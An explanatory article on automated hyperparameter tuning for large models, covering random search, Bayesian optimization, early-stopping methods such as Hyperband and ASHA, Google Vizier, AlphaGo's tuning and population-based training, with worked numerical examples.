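# Automated hyperparameter tuning for large models: search, population-based training and transfer from small models

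## What is a hyperparameter, and what does an automated search decide?

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable numbers, called weights, that are set during training. A language model starts with random weights. It reads text in short pieces, called tokens, and predicts each next one. After every batch of predictions, an algorithm called the optimizer uses the gradient to change the weights slightly in a direction that would reduce the error. Someone has to choose how large each change is, how much text is used for it and how many changes the run makes, because training does not learn these settings. They are called hyperparameters, which Franceschi, Donini and colleagues (2024) define in *Hyperparameter Optimization in Machine Learning* as variables that configure the behaviour of a learning algorithm.

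For a long time, people chose hyperparameters by hand. *Algorithms for Hyper-Parameter Optimization* notes that people can be very efficient at this when only a few trials are possible. Automated tuning takes over part of that job in one of three main ways. Search runs a number of trials and keeps the settings from the best one. Population-based training (PBT) trains many copies of a model at once, replaces weak copies with strong ones and changes their settings during training. Transfer tunes a small proxy model, which takes less compute to train, and uses the resulting settings for a large model.

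Training a large language model has two stages. In pretraining, the model is trained to predict the next token in a body of text that often runs to trillions of tokens. In post-training, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning then turn the model into a usable assistant. The usual score for a pretraining run is validation loss, the average prediction error on text held out from training, and lower is better. A loss of 3.1 means the model gave the correct next token a geometric mean probability of about 4.5 percent.

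### Five settings and how each goes wrong

Most language models train with the optimizer AdamW. *Straight to Zero* (2025) writes one step of it as

θₜ = (1 − ηλ) θₜ₋₁ − η · m̂ₜ / (√v̂ₜ + ε)

θ stands for the weights, m̂ for a running average of recent gradients, v̂ for a running average of their squares, and ε for a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Two hyperparameters appear directly. The learning rate η scales each step, and the weight decay λ shrinks the old weights slightly before the step.

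The learning rate is the hyperparameter that can most obviously ruin a training run. Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025), an account of how the company built its 3-billion-parameter model SmolLM3, includes a learning-rate sweep, a set of runs that differ only in that hyperparameter. The team trained a 1-billion-parameter model on 45 billion tokens at four learning rates. At 0.05, the loss shot up almost immediately and never recovered. At 0.0001, training was stable but much slower. Rates of 0.0005 and 0.005 performed about equally well, although one is ten times the other. For SmolLM3 itself, the team found 0.0003 slightly better than 0.0002 in short trials. An automated search that only minimized loss in those trials would have chosen 0.0003, but the team chose 0.0002 because the higher rate made instability more likely over a long run.

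Batch size is the amount of text used to compute each update. A small batch gives a noisy estimate of the gradient, and the run needs many steps, which must run one after another. Doubling the batch roughly halves the number of steps, up to a limit that *Practical Efficiency of Muon for Pretraining* (2025) defines as the critical batch size. Beyond that limit, the model needs more tokens to reach the same loss. *Predicting Training Re-evaluation Curves Enables Effective Data Curriculums for LLMs* (2025) reports a sweep over a 128-fold range of batch sizes on a 610-million-parameter model, in which the very largest batches ended with worse loss.

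Weight decay is a quieter setting. At a learning rate of 0.003 and a weight decay of 0.1, each step shrinks the weights by 0.03 percent, so the contribution of any one update fades to about a third after some 3,300 steps. Weight decay therefore controls how far back the optimizer's memory reaches. Too little lets old updates linger and the weights grow; too much erases what the model has learned. *Revisiting the Adam-SGD Gap in LLM Pre-Training* (2026) contains a sweep on a 130-million-parameter model at that same learning rate:

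| Weight decay | 0 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Validation loss | 3.112 | 3.110 | 3.103 | 3.100 | 3.096 | 3.106 |

The results from the best and worst values differ by half a percent. Four repeats with different random seeds all gave 3.11 after rounding, so the noise is small, but the rounding is too coarse to show whether 0.2 beats 0.1. An extreme value, such as a weight decay of 10, can substantially degrade pretraining, according to *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026). The effect of weight decay also depends on the data. In *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025), conventional language models did not need weight decay when they saw each text once, but did much worse without it when they saw the same text many times.

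Initialization scale is the typical size of the random starting weights. *Weight Initialization and Variance Dynamics in Deep Neural Networks and Large Language Models* (2025) tries 25 scales between 0.0001 and 10 on a small network. Training went smoothly between 0.01 and 0.1. Below about 0.001 the updates nearly vanished, and above 1 the loss became unstable. The reason is easy to see in a transformer, the standard architecture of language models, because each layer adds a correction to a signal that otherwise passes through unchanged. *Small Initialization Matters for Large Language Models* (2026) describes the scale with an exponent γ, where a larger γ means smaller weights. It finds that in a model of width d, the corrections start at about d^(1−γ) times the size of the signal. At γ = 1 the two are comparable in size, and pretraining loss is lowest. At γ = 1.5 and a width of 4,096, the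 corrections would be one sixty-fourth the size of the signal, and the network could barely transform its input early in training.

A schedule changes a hyperparameter's value during a run. The learning rate normally climbs from near zero during a warmup, then either declines gradually or stays at its peak until a late, steep decay. *K2-Horizon* (2026), the technical report on a family of open models with 0.9 to 375 billion parameters, compares loss spikes, or sudden jumps in the training loss, under different schedules. The smallest model followed a declining schedule, and 91 percent of its spikes fell in the first 40 percent of the run. The larger models held their peak rate throughout pretraining and continued to spike. In the 375-billion-parameter run, the loss once jumped from 0.9 to about 18, and it spiked again at nearly the same step on most restarts until the run went back about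 3,500 steps. The K2 team suspects the constant learning rate but did not isolate it as the cause. The learning rate can also decay too far. In the *K2-V2* (2025) run, the overall size of the weights stopped changing once the rate fell below 0.0000015, perhaps because the updates had become too small for the numerical precision.

These settings depend on one another. AdamW multiplies the weight decay coefficient λ by the learning rate η, so changing the learning rate also changes how fast the weights decay. A larger batch usually needs a higher learning rate. Tuning the settings one at a time can therefore miss the best combination.

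### One optimization inside another

For any given settings s, training looks for the weights that minimize the training error. Tuning looks for the s whose trained model scores best. Written out, with S for the set of allowed settings:

inner problem: w(s) = the weights that training produces under settings s

outer problem: choose s in S to minimize f(s) = score of w(s) on held-out data

The score f is the objective, and evaluating it at one point takes a training run. The objective usually has no usable formula and may have several local minima and wide flat stretches. Two runs with the same s can give different scores because the starting weights and data order are random.

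Minimizing training error over weights and hyperparameters together fails, as Franceschi and colleagues explain using a simple text classifier whose training error includes a penalty on large weights. The strength of the penalty is a hyperparameter, allowed to range from 0.00001 to 100,000. Since the penalty can only add to the training error, joint minimization would always choose 0.00001, whatever the data, which is too weak to restrain the weights. The search therefore needs to score each setting by its error on held-out data, which training did not minimize. A search that compares many models on the same held-out data starts to fit the noise in that data, so an unbiased estimate of the winner's quality requires another dataset, used in neither training nor the search.

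The objective can be a win rate instead of an error rate. When DeepMind tuned its Go program AlphaGo, the objective was the share of games won against a fixed version of the program. Bayesian optimization, which uses the results so far to choose the next trial, raised that share from 50 to 66.5 percent.

### The four parts of a search

Any search needs a space of options, a rule for proposing trials, an objective and a budget. People normally choose all four. The program then decides which options to try and which of them is best.

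How much an automated search can decide depends heavily on its search space. Franceschi and colleagues describe how Yogatama and colleagues tuned a plain logistic regression to classify product reviews as positive or negative. Their search space included both the penalty and the choice of text features, which others had fixed in advance. The tuned model reached 91.56 percent accuracy, compared with 91.58 and 92.22 percent for two neural networks.

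The choice of objective can change which setting a search selects. To choose a batch size for the largest *K2-Horizon* model, its developers trained small models of three widths with two batch sizes each, one half the other, and took the best of nine learning rates in every case. At a width of 640, the smaller batch lowered the final training loss by 5.1 percent but raised the validation loss by 0.1 percent, so an automated search would have chosen the smaller batch if it minimized training loss and the larger if it minimized validation loss. At the other two widths, the smaller batch lowered both losses, though it lowered validation loss by much less, and the team halved the batch size it had planned for the large model, from 67 to 34 million tokens.

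The budget may be a number of trials, a sum of money or an amount of time. It usually runs out before anyone can show that the best settings found are the best possible, but practitioners mostly want a clear improvement over the settings they already had.

### Grid search and random search

The simplest proposal rule is a grid, which lists a few values for each setting and tries every combination. The number of runs grows exponentially with the number of settings. Five settings with five values each require 5⁵ = 3,125 runs, and a sixth setting raises that to 15,625.

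Random search draws the settings for each trial independently from the same space, such as learning rates between 0.00001 and 0.1 on a logarithmic scale. *Random Search for Hyper-Parameter Optimization* (Bergstra and Bengio, 2012) showed why this is usually no worse than searching a grid. Suppose only one of two settings affects the result. A three-by-three grid uses nine runs to test three values of that setting, each three times, while nine random trials test nine different values. A grid over that setting alone would do as well, but the researcher doesn't know beforehand which setting matters.

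Bergstra and Bengio trained small neural networks on eight image-classification tasks for which an earlier group had run grid searches averaging about 100 trials. Random search over the same seven hyperparameters matched or beat those grids with 8 trials. They then analyzed the results statistically and found that only one to four of the seven had much influence on any given task. The learning rate was always one of them, but the others, such as the number of hidden units or the weight penalty, varied by task. When they enlarged the search space with options for preprocessing the images, many of them harmful, random search needed 32 trials to beat the old grids consistently. With 64 or more, it found better models than those found in the smaller space.

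If a fraction p of the search space gives good results, the chance that at least one of K random trials lands there is 1 − (1 − p)^K. Suppose three settings matter and each has to fall in the better half of its range. Then p is one eighth, and 23 trials give a 95 percent chance of finding a good combination. Random search still needs only 23 trials if the space grows to thirty settings and the other 27 don't matter, while a grid with two values per setting grows from 8 runs to over a billion.

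Random search has weaknesses too. It leaves gaps, because four random draws over two settings land in four different quarters of the square only about one time in eleven. It also learns nothing from earlier trials, which becomes a problem when many settings matter and good regions are small. Bergstra and Bengio tested it on deep belief networks, an older architecture with 32 hyperparameters in their setup. Random search matched an expert's mixture of manual and grid search on four of seven data sets, beat it on one and lost on two. *Algorithms for Hyper-Parameter Optimization* describes random search as unreliable for these networks and reports significantly better results, on the hardest of the problems, from methods that use previous trials to choose each new one.

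### When a single run costs millions

All of this assumes that one can afford dozens of complete runs. The main pretraining run of SmolLM3, a small model by current standards, used 384 GPUs for 30 days. A grid of 3,125 such runs would take about 257 years on the same GPUs. At a million dollars a run, the grid would cost more than three billion dollars, and 23 random trials would still cost 23 million. Hugging Face advises against exhaustive grids and ran over 100 smaller experiments instead. These experiments and debugging used 161,280 GPU hours, more than half as much as the main run.

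The three families of methods save compute or time in different ways. Search aims to need fewer complete training runs, either by choosing trials better, as Bayesian optimization does, or by stopping poor ones early. Early stopping is possible because a run meant to last 64 passes over the data, for example, yields a usable score after each pass. Population-based training still trains every copy of the model in its population, but the copies run in parallel, so tuning takes about as long as one training run. It produces a schedule of hyperparameter values, whereas ordinary search returns fixed values.

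Transfer runs the search on small models and applies the result to the large one. The *K2-Horizon* batch-size test covered three widths, two batch sizes and nine learning rates, which multiplies out to 54 runs, all on models far smaller than the 375-billion-parameter model the result was meant for. Parameterizations such as muP, which are rules for changing initialization and learning rates with model size, aim to keep the best learning rate the same as a model gets wider. Without such a rule, the best rate tends to change. It also depends on the length of training, so the best rate in a short trial may not be the best over the full run. In Hugging Face's experience with small trials in general, a change that hurts a small model can be ruled out for the large one with some confidence, but a change that helps needs longer trials on models closer to the final size before anyone should rely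 on it.

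## How does Bayesian optimization choose the next trial?

Bayesian optimization uses the results of earlier trials to choose the next one, whereas random search ignores them. It fits a surrogate, a statistical model that predicts the score of any hyperparameter setting from those results. A prediction takes a fraction of a second and a trial may take days, so the program can compare predictions for thousands of candidates before choosing one to train.

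The idea goes back at least to papers that J. Močkus wrote in the 1970s. In the version that Franceschi and colleagues set out, the program runs a few warm-up trials, often at random settings, and then repeats four steps:

1. Fit the surrogate to all the results so far.
2. Rate candidate settings with an acquisition function, a formula that turns each prediction into a measure of how worthwhile a trial there would be.
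3. Train a model with the highest-rated candidate.
4. Add the result to the data and return to step 1, until the budget runs out.

The acquisition function has to balance trying settings with low predicted loss against trying settings where the surrogate's predictions are uncertain. Always choosing the lowest predicted loss would typically leave the search stuck near the first decent setting it found, while always choosing the most uncertain setting would waste many trials on bad regions. The surrogate therefore has to supply a measure of uncertainty with each prediction.

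### Gaussian processes

The classic surrogate is a Gaussian process, which rests on the assumption that similar settings give similar scores. A function called a kernel expresses the similarity of two settings as a number. One common choice is

k(s, s′) = a² · exp(−r² / 2)

where a is the typical spread of the scores and r is the distance between the settings. Each hyperparameter has its own unit of distance, called a length scale, which the program can estimate from the trials. A hyperparameter that barely affects the score ends up with a long length scale, so moving along it hardly changes the prediction.

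For a new setting s, the Gaussian process predicts a normal distribution with

mean: μ(s) = qᵀ (K + τ²I)⁻¹ y

variance: σ²(s) = k(s, s) − qᵀ (K + τ²I)⁻¹ q

Here y is the vector of past scores, with their expected average subtracted. K is the matrix of similarities between every pair of past trials, q is the vector of similarities between each past trial and s, I is the identity matrix, and τ² is the variance of the noise in a single score.

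For example, suppose losses in the search space average 2.60 with a standard deviation of 0.10, and the only trial so far gave a loss of 2.50, measured without noise. At that setting, the surrogate predicts 2.50 with no uncertainty. One length scale away, similarity to the tried setting has fallen to 61 percent of its maximum, so the surrogate predicts 2.54 with a standard deviation of 0.08. Three length scales away, the trial provides almost no information, and the prediction is back to 2.60 with a standard deviation of 0.10.

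Doubling the number of trials makes the matrix inverse take eight times as much computation, so Gaussian processes become impractical after a few thousand trials. It is also hard to design kernels for search spaces that have many dimensions, non-numeric settings such as the choice of optimizer, or settings that only sometimes apply, such as the width of an optional layer.

### Expected improvement

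The best-known acquisition function, expected improvement, is the average amount by which a candidate would beat the best loss so far, counting any worse result as zero. For a normal prediction it has a simple formula:

EI(s) = (b − μ) · Φ(z) + σ · φ(z), where z = (b − μ) / σ

b is the best loss so far, Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z, and φ(z) is the height of the bell curve at z.

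Suppose the best loss so far is 2.50. Candidate A has a predicted loss of 2.48 with a standard deviation of 0.01, and candidate B has a predicted loss of 2.52 with a standard deviation of 0.10. For A, z is 2 and the expected improvement is 0.02 × 0.977 + 0.01 × 0.054, or about 0.020. For B, z is −0.2 and the expected improvement is −0.02 × 0.421 + 0.10 × 0.391, or about 0.031. The program tries B because its gain could be much larger, even though B will probably turn out worse than the current best. If B's standard deviation were only 0.06, its expected improvement would be 0.015 and the program would try A instead.

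Other acquisition functions weigh risk differently. Probability of improvement, an older one, counts only the chance of beating the best loss and ignores the size of the gain. The lower confidence bound subtracts a multiple of the standard deviation from the predicted loss and picks the lowest result. With a multiple of 1.8, the candidates compare as follows:

| | A | B, deviation 0.10 | B, deviation 0.06 |
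|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of beating 2.50 | 98% | 42% | 37% |
| Expected improvement | 0.020 | 0.031 | 0.015 |
| Lower confidence bound | 2.46 | 2.34 | 2.41 |

Probability of improvement would choose A in both cases, and the confidence bound would choose B in both. Someone has to pick the multiple used in the confidence bound, whereas expected improvement has no such setting.

Franceschi and colleagues illustrate two rounds of the loop on a curve with a single hyperparameter. The first new trial is at 8.5, in the middle of a wide untested gap between 7 and 11. Its result removes most of the uncertainty there, and expected improvement then peaks at about 2.7, very close to the true minimum. They also tuned two penalty strengths of a decision-tree classifier, using 50 random seeds, and Bayesian optimization consistently did better than random search.

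### Tree Parzen estimators, random forests and CMA-ES

*Algorithms for Hyper-Parameter Optimization* introduced the tree Parzen estimator (TPE). A Gaussian process predicts the score from the settings, whereas TPE models the settings given the score. It splits past trials into a good group, such as the best 15 percent, and the rest, then estimates how densely each group covers the search space. It draws candidates from the good group's distribution and picks the one with the highest ratio of good density to poor density. Suppose that after 100 trials, 9 of the best 15 used a learning rate between 0.001 and 0.003, and only 17 of the other 85 did. The ratio for that range is 60 percent to 20 percent, or 3. Ranking candidates by this ratio is equivalent to ranking them by expected improvement over the score that separates the groups. TPE's computing time grows only in proportion to the number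 of trials, and it handles categorical and conditional settings well. But the original version estimates the density of each hyperparameter separately, so it can miss settings that work well only in combination.

SMAC (Sequential Model-based Algorithm Configuration) uses a random forest, a collection of decision trees, as its surrogate. Each tree sorts past trials into groups using a series of tests, such as whether the learning rate was above 0.002, and predicts a new trial's score as the average score of the group it falls into. SMAC uses the average of the trees' predictions as its overall prediction and their spread as its uncertainty. These tests work as well for categorical settings, such as the choice of optimizer, as for numerical ones.

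The covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy (CMA-ES) does not use a surrogate. It draws a generation of settings from a multivariate normal distribution, trains a model with each, and moves the distribution towards the best settings. By default, the new center is a weighted average of the better half of the generation, with higher-ranked settings weighted more. In a generation of six, the top three get weights of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. If their learning rates were 10⁻³, 10⁻³·⁴ and 10⁻³·⁶, the next generation would center on 10⁻³·²³, or about 0.0006. The same three trials also change the distribution's shape, so if high learning rates did well only with large batches, the next generation would combine the two more often.

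CMA-ES uses only the ranking of trials, so a run whose loss explodes just counts as the worst in its generation. All trials in a generation can also run at once. For these reasons, Loshchilov and Hutter proposed it in *CMA-ES for Hyperparameter Optimization of Deep Neural Networks* (2016), and compared it with Bayesian optimization on a small image classifier, using 30 GPUs in parallel. According to *Hyperparameter Tuning in Echo State Networks* (2022), CMA-ES eventually came out ahead with enough trials, but the large number of trials is one of its main drawbacks. *Dark Quest II* (2026) uses it to tune a network that predicts how matter clusters in the universe, partly because the scores were noisy and the settings interacted strongly. In a newer alternative, from *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026), a language model reads the list of past trials and proposes the next one.

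### Stopping weak trials early

Successive halving is the simplest way to save compute by stopping poor trials early. For example, it can start with 81 random settings and train each for one unit, such as one pass over the data. It then trains the best 27 to a total of three units each, the best nine to nine units, the best three to 27 units and the last one to 81 units. If training restarts in every round, each of the five rounds uses 81 units, for a total of 405. Continuing from saved checkpoints reduces the total to 297. Training all 81 settings in full would take 6,561 units.

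It is hard to choose how much training to give each setting before the first cut. Li, Jamieson and colleagues (2016) point out in *Hyperband* that two settings are certain to rank correctly only once each loss is within a certain distance of its final value, namely half the gap between the two final losses. If the final losses will be 2.50 and 2.52, both runs have to be within 0.01 of their final values. The right time to cut therefore depends on how fast the losses settle and how close together they finish, and nobody knows either beforehand.

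Hyperband spreads the risk by running successive halving several times with different first cuts. For a maximum of 81 units, the schedule is:

| Settings at the start | 81 | 27 | 9 | 6 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Units before the first cut | 1 | 3 | 9 | 27 | 81 |
| Total cost in units | 405 | 324 | 243 | 324 | 405 |

The last column is plain random search with five complete runs. One full cycle tests 128 settings and uses 1,701 units, as much as 21 complete runs.

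Li and colleagues tuned eight hyperparameters of an image classifier on three data sets. Hyperband was over 20 times faster than random search and, on two of the data sets, more than ten times faster than the standard Bayesian methods. On the third, which contains house numbers from street photographs, it found a good setting sooner, but a version of SMAC with early stopping beat it. In most of these tests, Hyperband's most aggressive schedule did even better by itself, so the early losses were a good guide to the final ones and the cautious schedules mostly just added compute.

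On a large cluster, successive halving wastes time because every run in a round has to finish before any can advance. ASHA, the asynchronous version, promotes a setting as soon as it ranks in the top third (or another fraction the user chooses) of the results so far at that stage. If no setting qualifies, a free machine starts a new one. Some promotions are mistakes, but their number should grow only roughly as the square root of the number of settings tested. In *A System for Massively Parallel Hyperparameter Tuning* (Li, Jamieson and colleagues, 2018), one image task took about 700 minutes on a single machine and under 25 minutes on 25 machines.

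The same paper describes a test with 500 machines on an older, recurrent type of language model. ASHA reached a perplexity (the exponential of the loss) of 80 about three times as fast as Google's Vizier. ASHA's best model reached 76.6, compared with a published 78.4 for the largest model in the search space. The comparison with Vizier somewhat favors ASHA, because the researchers left Vizier's early-stopping rule off due to a bug in its code at the time.

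Hyperband and ASHA both draw their settings at random, so a surrogate could still improve which settings they try. *BOHB* (Falkner, Klein and Hutter, 2018) keeps Hyperband's schedule but replaces most of the random draws with proposals from a form of TPE that models all hyperparameters jointly. It fits a separate model to the results at each training length and uses the one for the longest length with enough results, which is nine when there are six hyperparameters. Falkner and colleagues report that BOHB started as fast as Hyperband and often found good settings more than ten times faster than Bayesian optimization with full runs. The ASHA researchers found less benefit in their parallel tests. BOHB ended slightly ahead on one image task but did worse than plain successive halving on another, because it favored settings that took longer to train. Each team was testing its own method, but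 together the results suggest that early stopping provides most of the speedup and the surrogate adds a smaller gain that depends on the task.

### When early results mislead

Successive halving assumes that the ranking of runs after a short time resembles their ranking at the end. The learning rate is the setting most likely to violate this assumption. A high rate moves the weights quickly but also makes them bounce around a good solution, which adds to the loss until the rate decays. Suppose that halfway through training, a high-rate run and a low-rate run would have losses of 2.40 and 2.50 without the bouncing, which adds 0.20 to the first and 0.02 to the second. The measured losses are 2.60 and 2.52, so a cut at this point removes the high-rate run. If both rates had decayed to near zero first, the high-rate run would have had the lower loss by 0.10.

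Wu, Ren and Liao (2018), in *Understanding Short-Horizon Bias in Stochastic Meta-Optimization*, studied this effect in a different kind of tuner, which adjusts the learning rate by gradient descent on the loss a short time ahead. Even when it looked 100 steps ahead, the tuner chose learning rates several orders of magnitude too low. They did not test successive halving, but its early cuts are also based on short-term loss. In the commercial product that the ASHA team built, the default allowed a first cut after 1/256 of a full run. If the learning rate warmed up over the first 1% of training, that cut would come before it reached its peak.

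One remedy is to compress the learning-rate schedule so that each short trial includes its own decay. But each trial is then a complete small training run and cannot simply continue at the next stage. Another remedy is to reduce something other than training time, such as the amount of training data. Franceschi and colleagues show a classifier of handwritten digits for which the ranking of settings stayed fairly consistent as the training set grew. BOHB limits the damage from misleading short runs by eventually basing its proposals only on full-length results and by always drawing a fixed share of its settings at random. If that share is a third and Hyperband runs five schedules, BOHB is at most 15 times slower than random search, even when short runs do not predict full-length results at all.

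### Vizier and AlphaGo

*Open Source Vizier* (Song, Perel and colleagues, 2022) reports that Google Vizier is the standard tuning service inside Google, with thousands of users. By 2024 it had tuned more than 70 million objectives. *The Vizier Gaussian Process Bandit Algorithm* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes its default method, a Gaussian process with a confidence bound instead of expected improvement. The bound uses a relatively high multiple of the standard deviation, 1.8. A Gaussian process is least certain at the edges of the search space, so a high multiple would ordinarily send many early trials into the corners. Vizier prevents this by keeping new trials near earlier ones at first and gradually loosening the limit.

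Before fitting the surrogate, Vizier compresses all scores worse than the median so that one disastrous run does not distort the predictions for the others. It scores a failed run as worse than the worst real result by half the range of the scores, which steers the search away from that region. To use many machines at once, Vizier chooses new trials while others are still running. The variance formula above depends on the trials' locations but not their scores, so Vizier can include an unfinished trial when it computes the variance and send the next one elsewhere.

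The best-documented historical case of Bayesian optimization is AlphaGo, which beat Lee Sedol in 2016. *Bayesian Optimization in AlphaGo* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2018) describes how the team tuned the way the program searched for moves during a game. The team did not use it to tune the training of the neural networks, because they already had reliable methods for that. Each tuning task covered 3 to 10 hyperparameters.

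The team had first tried a grid search on one hyperparameter at a time. Testing each value took 1,000 games against a fixed version of the program, or 6.7 hours on 400 GPUs, so six hyperparameters with five values each would have taken more than eight days. With Bayesian optimization, they played only 50 games per trial. The win rate from 50 games has a standard error of about 7 percentage points, compared with 1.6 for 1,000 games, but they gave the Gaussian process each result along with its standard error. At the end they chose the setting with the highest predicted win rate, since the highest observed rate might have been due to luck.

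Tuning AlphaGo's move search raised its win rate against the untuned version from 50 to 63.2 percent in one round of development and to 64.4 percent in another. The paper's abstract gives 66.5 percent for the version that played Lee Sedol, but in the results section that figure is for a tuned formula for allocating thinking time, measured against a fixed 30 seconds per move. The gains were larger for fast versions, which generated training data by playing with about a quarter of a second per move. Four of these gained 129 to 300 Elo points, equivalent to winning 68 to 85 percent of games against their untuned versions.

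The optimizer found settings very different from the hand-tuned ones. Several depended on each other so strongly that tuning them one at a time, or in some cases even in pairs, could not have reached the same values. AlphaGo judged positions by a weighted mix of a neural network's estimate and quick simulated games. As development went on, the optimizer put increasing weight on the network, and the team eventually dropped the simulated games from later versions. AlphaGo's successor, AlphaGo Zero, was also tuned with Bayesian optimization, and AlphaZero reused the resulting settings, according to *Learning to Play* (2026).

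### Noise, divergence and the cost of full runs

AlphaGo was well suited to Bayesian optimization because a trial took minutes to hours, there were at most ten hyperparameters, and a few hundred trials were feasible. The noise was also easy to calculate, which it isn't for a training run. If the loss has a standard deviation of 0.01 across repeated runs with the same settings, and two settings truly differ by 0.005, it takes about 32 runs of each to separate them by two standard errors. A surrogate can pool information from neighboring trials, but it has to model the noise separately from its uncertainty about the true loss, because more trials reduce only that uncertainty. *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025), which tuned language models to imitate the decisions of human subjects, ran each setting several times and passed the measured noise to the surrogate.

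Divergence causes a different problem, because a Gaussian process models the score as changing smoothly. A slightly higher learning rate can make a good run diverge, and developers who tune a separate rate for each module of a network encounter many such abrupt changes. In the 500-machine test, some settings gave perplexities orders of magnitude above the average. Li and colleagues capped the perplexities at 1,000 before passing them to Vizier, but its performance still suffered badly. Leaving out failed runs doesn't solve this, because the surrogate then has no evidence against the region where they failed and may keep proposing trials there.

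More hyperparameters make every surrogate less informative. If each of ten hyperparameters has only three distinguishable levels, there are 59,049 combinations, and after a hundred trials nearly all of them are not close to any that was tried. Li and colleagues note in the Hyperband paper that standard Bayesian optimization performs about as well as random search when there are many hyperparameters. Specialized methods assume that only a few hyperparameters matter or that their effects add up, and they do better only if that assumption is right.

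For a large language model, the main limit is usually the number of full-size runs. The successive-halving schedule with 81 settings uses as much compute as five complete runs. For SmolLM3, whose main run took 30 days, this schedule would take 150 days on the same GPUs, and one full cycle of Hyperband would take almost 21 months.

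## How does population-based training change settings in the middle of a run?

Population-based training (PBT) begins like random search, with a population of models that have different random weights and randomly drawn hyperparameters. The models train in parallel, and PBT repeatedly replaces weak ones with copies of stronger ones, which then continue training.

Jaderberg, Dalibard and colleagues (2017), in *Population Based Training of Neural Networks*, set out a cycle that every member repeats until training ends:

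1. Train for some number of steps with the current hyperparameters.
2. Evaluate the model on the objective and post the score where the other members can read it.
3. Exploit: if the score is poor compared with the rest of the population, replace the model's weights and hyperparameters with those of a better member.
4. Explore: after copying, change the copied hyperparameters a little, then return to step 1.

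A member with a good enough score skips steps 3 and 4 and continues training. The objective in step 2 can be any number that a program can compute from the model, not just the training loss, even if gradient descent could not optimize it directly.

The team tried several rules for exploiting. Under truncation selection, a member in the bottom 20 percent copies a random member of the top 20 percent. Under another rule, a member picks another member at random and copies it only if a statistical test shows that its last ten scores are better. To explore, a member multiplies each setting by 0.8 or 1.2, or draws a new value from the original range. The PBT scheduler in Ray, an open-source library for running programs on many machines, uses the same two factors by default. Its default cutoff is 25 percent, and its default chance of drawing a new value is also 25 percent.

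Members do not have to wait for each other, and the method needs little more than a shared folder for scores and saved weights. However, it can only tune settings that make sense to change during training, such as the learning rate and weight decay. It cannot tune the scale of the initial weights. It also cannot tune the number of layers, because the copied weights would no longer fit the network.

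### Where the schedule comes from

Suppose PBT compares the scores of ten members every 2,000 steps. Member 3 starts with a learning rate of 0.0010 and leads after the first round. Member 7 is last, so it copies member 3's weights and learning rate, multiplies the rate by 1.2 and continues at 0.0012. By the next round member 7 leads, and member 1 copies it and cuts the rate to 0.00096. If member 1 has the best model at the end, PBT returns that model along with the schedule that produced it, which was 0.0010, then 0.0012, then 0.00096. Nobody set this schedule in advance, and members 3, 7 and 1 each trained the winning weights for one stage of it.

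Repeated changes compound quickly. Ten cuts in a row, each multiplying the learning rate by 0.8, bring it to about 0.11 of its original value, and ten rises by a factor of 1.2 bring it to about 6.2 times. A cut and a rise together leave the rate at 96 percent of its earlier value, so after 50 of each it would be at 13 percent of where it began, even if selection favored neither higher nor lower rates. Later versions of PBT often pair 0.8 with 1.25, which cancel exactly.

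### The original experiments

Jaderberg and colleagues tested PBT on three kinds of problem. In reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trial and error from rewards, they compared it with random search using the same number of members. In translation and image generation, they compared it with learning-rate schedules that people had already tuned heavily.

| Task | Members | Measure | Without PBT | With PBT |
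|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind Lab, 15 3D levels | 40 | Percent of human score | 93 | 106 |
| Atari, 4 games | 80 | Percent of human score | 147 | 181 |
| StarCraft II, 6 mini-games | 30 | Percent of human score | 36 | 39 |
| English-to-German translation | 32 | BLEU | 22.30 | 22.65 |
| Image generation | 45 | Inception score | 6.45 | 6.89 |

BLEU measures how closely a translation's wording matches human reference translations. Training cannot normally optimize it directly, so the translation models trained on an ordinary loss while PBT selected them by BLEU. The Inception score uses an image classifier to rate how recognizable and varied generated images are. The team selected image generators with one classifier and reported scores from another, because selecting on the reported score might have produced models that scored well on that classifier without generating better images.

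PBT produced some schedules that people would be unlikely to write. In translation, the learning rate roughly followed the hand-tuned curve, with a steep early rise and a long decline. The rate of dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, rose almost tenfold, fell back to its starting value and then slowly climbed again. In a maze level that required remembering where the goal was, PBT gradually lengthened the stretch of experience the agent learned from at each update. The agent's final score was 149 percent of the human level, compared with 114 percent for random search.

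PBT's results depended heavily on population size. With 10 members, it did no better than random search on two of the four Atari games. On one of these, Amidar, PBT scored 1,511 and random search scored 1,742. With 80 members, PBT scored 3,018 on Amidar and random search scored 2,055. The team recommends at least 20 members.

Some of PBT's gain comes from copying weights rather than from finding better hyperparameters. In reinforcement learning, two agents with identical settings can perform very differently because one found a good strategy by chance, and PBT spreads that strategy by copying the agent's weights. On one DeepMind Lab level, random search scored 77, PBT that copied only weights scored 56, PBT that copied only hyperparameters scored 44, and the full method scored 88. The full method was best on three of the four levels in this test. In *Multiple-Frequencies Population-Based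 Training*, Doulazmi, Lehuger and colleagues (2025) gave 32 agents the same fixed hyperparameters throughout training. On two simulated robots, copying weights alone still beat training the agents separately. An improvement over random search is therefore weak evidence that PBT found good settings, unless someone tests those settings by training a new model with them.

### Reusing a schedule on larger models

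Ho, Liang and colleagues (2019), in *Population Based Augmentation*, built their method around that test. They used PBT to tune data augmentation, which alters training images, for example by rotating them or changing their colors, to give a classifier more varied examples. The search covered 15 operations, each appearing twice with its own probability and strength, giving 60 hyperparameters that all started at zero. Sixteen small networks trained on 4,000 images, and every three epochs (passes over the data) those in the bottom quarter copied from the top quarter. Ho and colleagues then discarded the sixteen networks and used the best schedule to train larger networks on the full set of 50,000 images.

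The search took 5 GPU hours. An earlier method, AutoAugment, had trained 15,000 small networks to find a fixed policy for the same data, which took about 5,000 GPU hours on a different type of GPU. The best error rates were nearly identical, 1.46 percent with the PBT schedule and 1.48 percent with AutoAugment. On two other image data sets, AutoAugment was ahead by 0.1 to 0.2 points. The main advance was therefore the reduction in compute. Augmentation has most of its effect late in training, so judging a fixed policy takes an almost complete run, whereas two schedules that differ only after epoch 60 can share the first 60 epochs.

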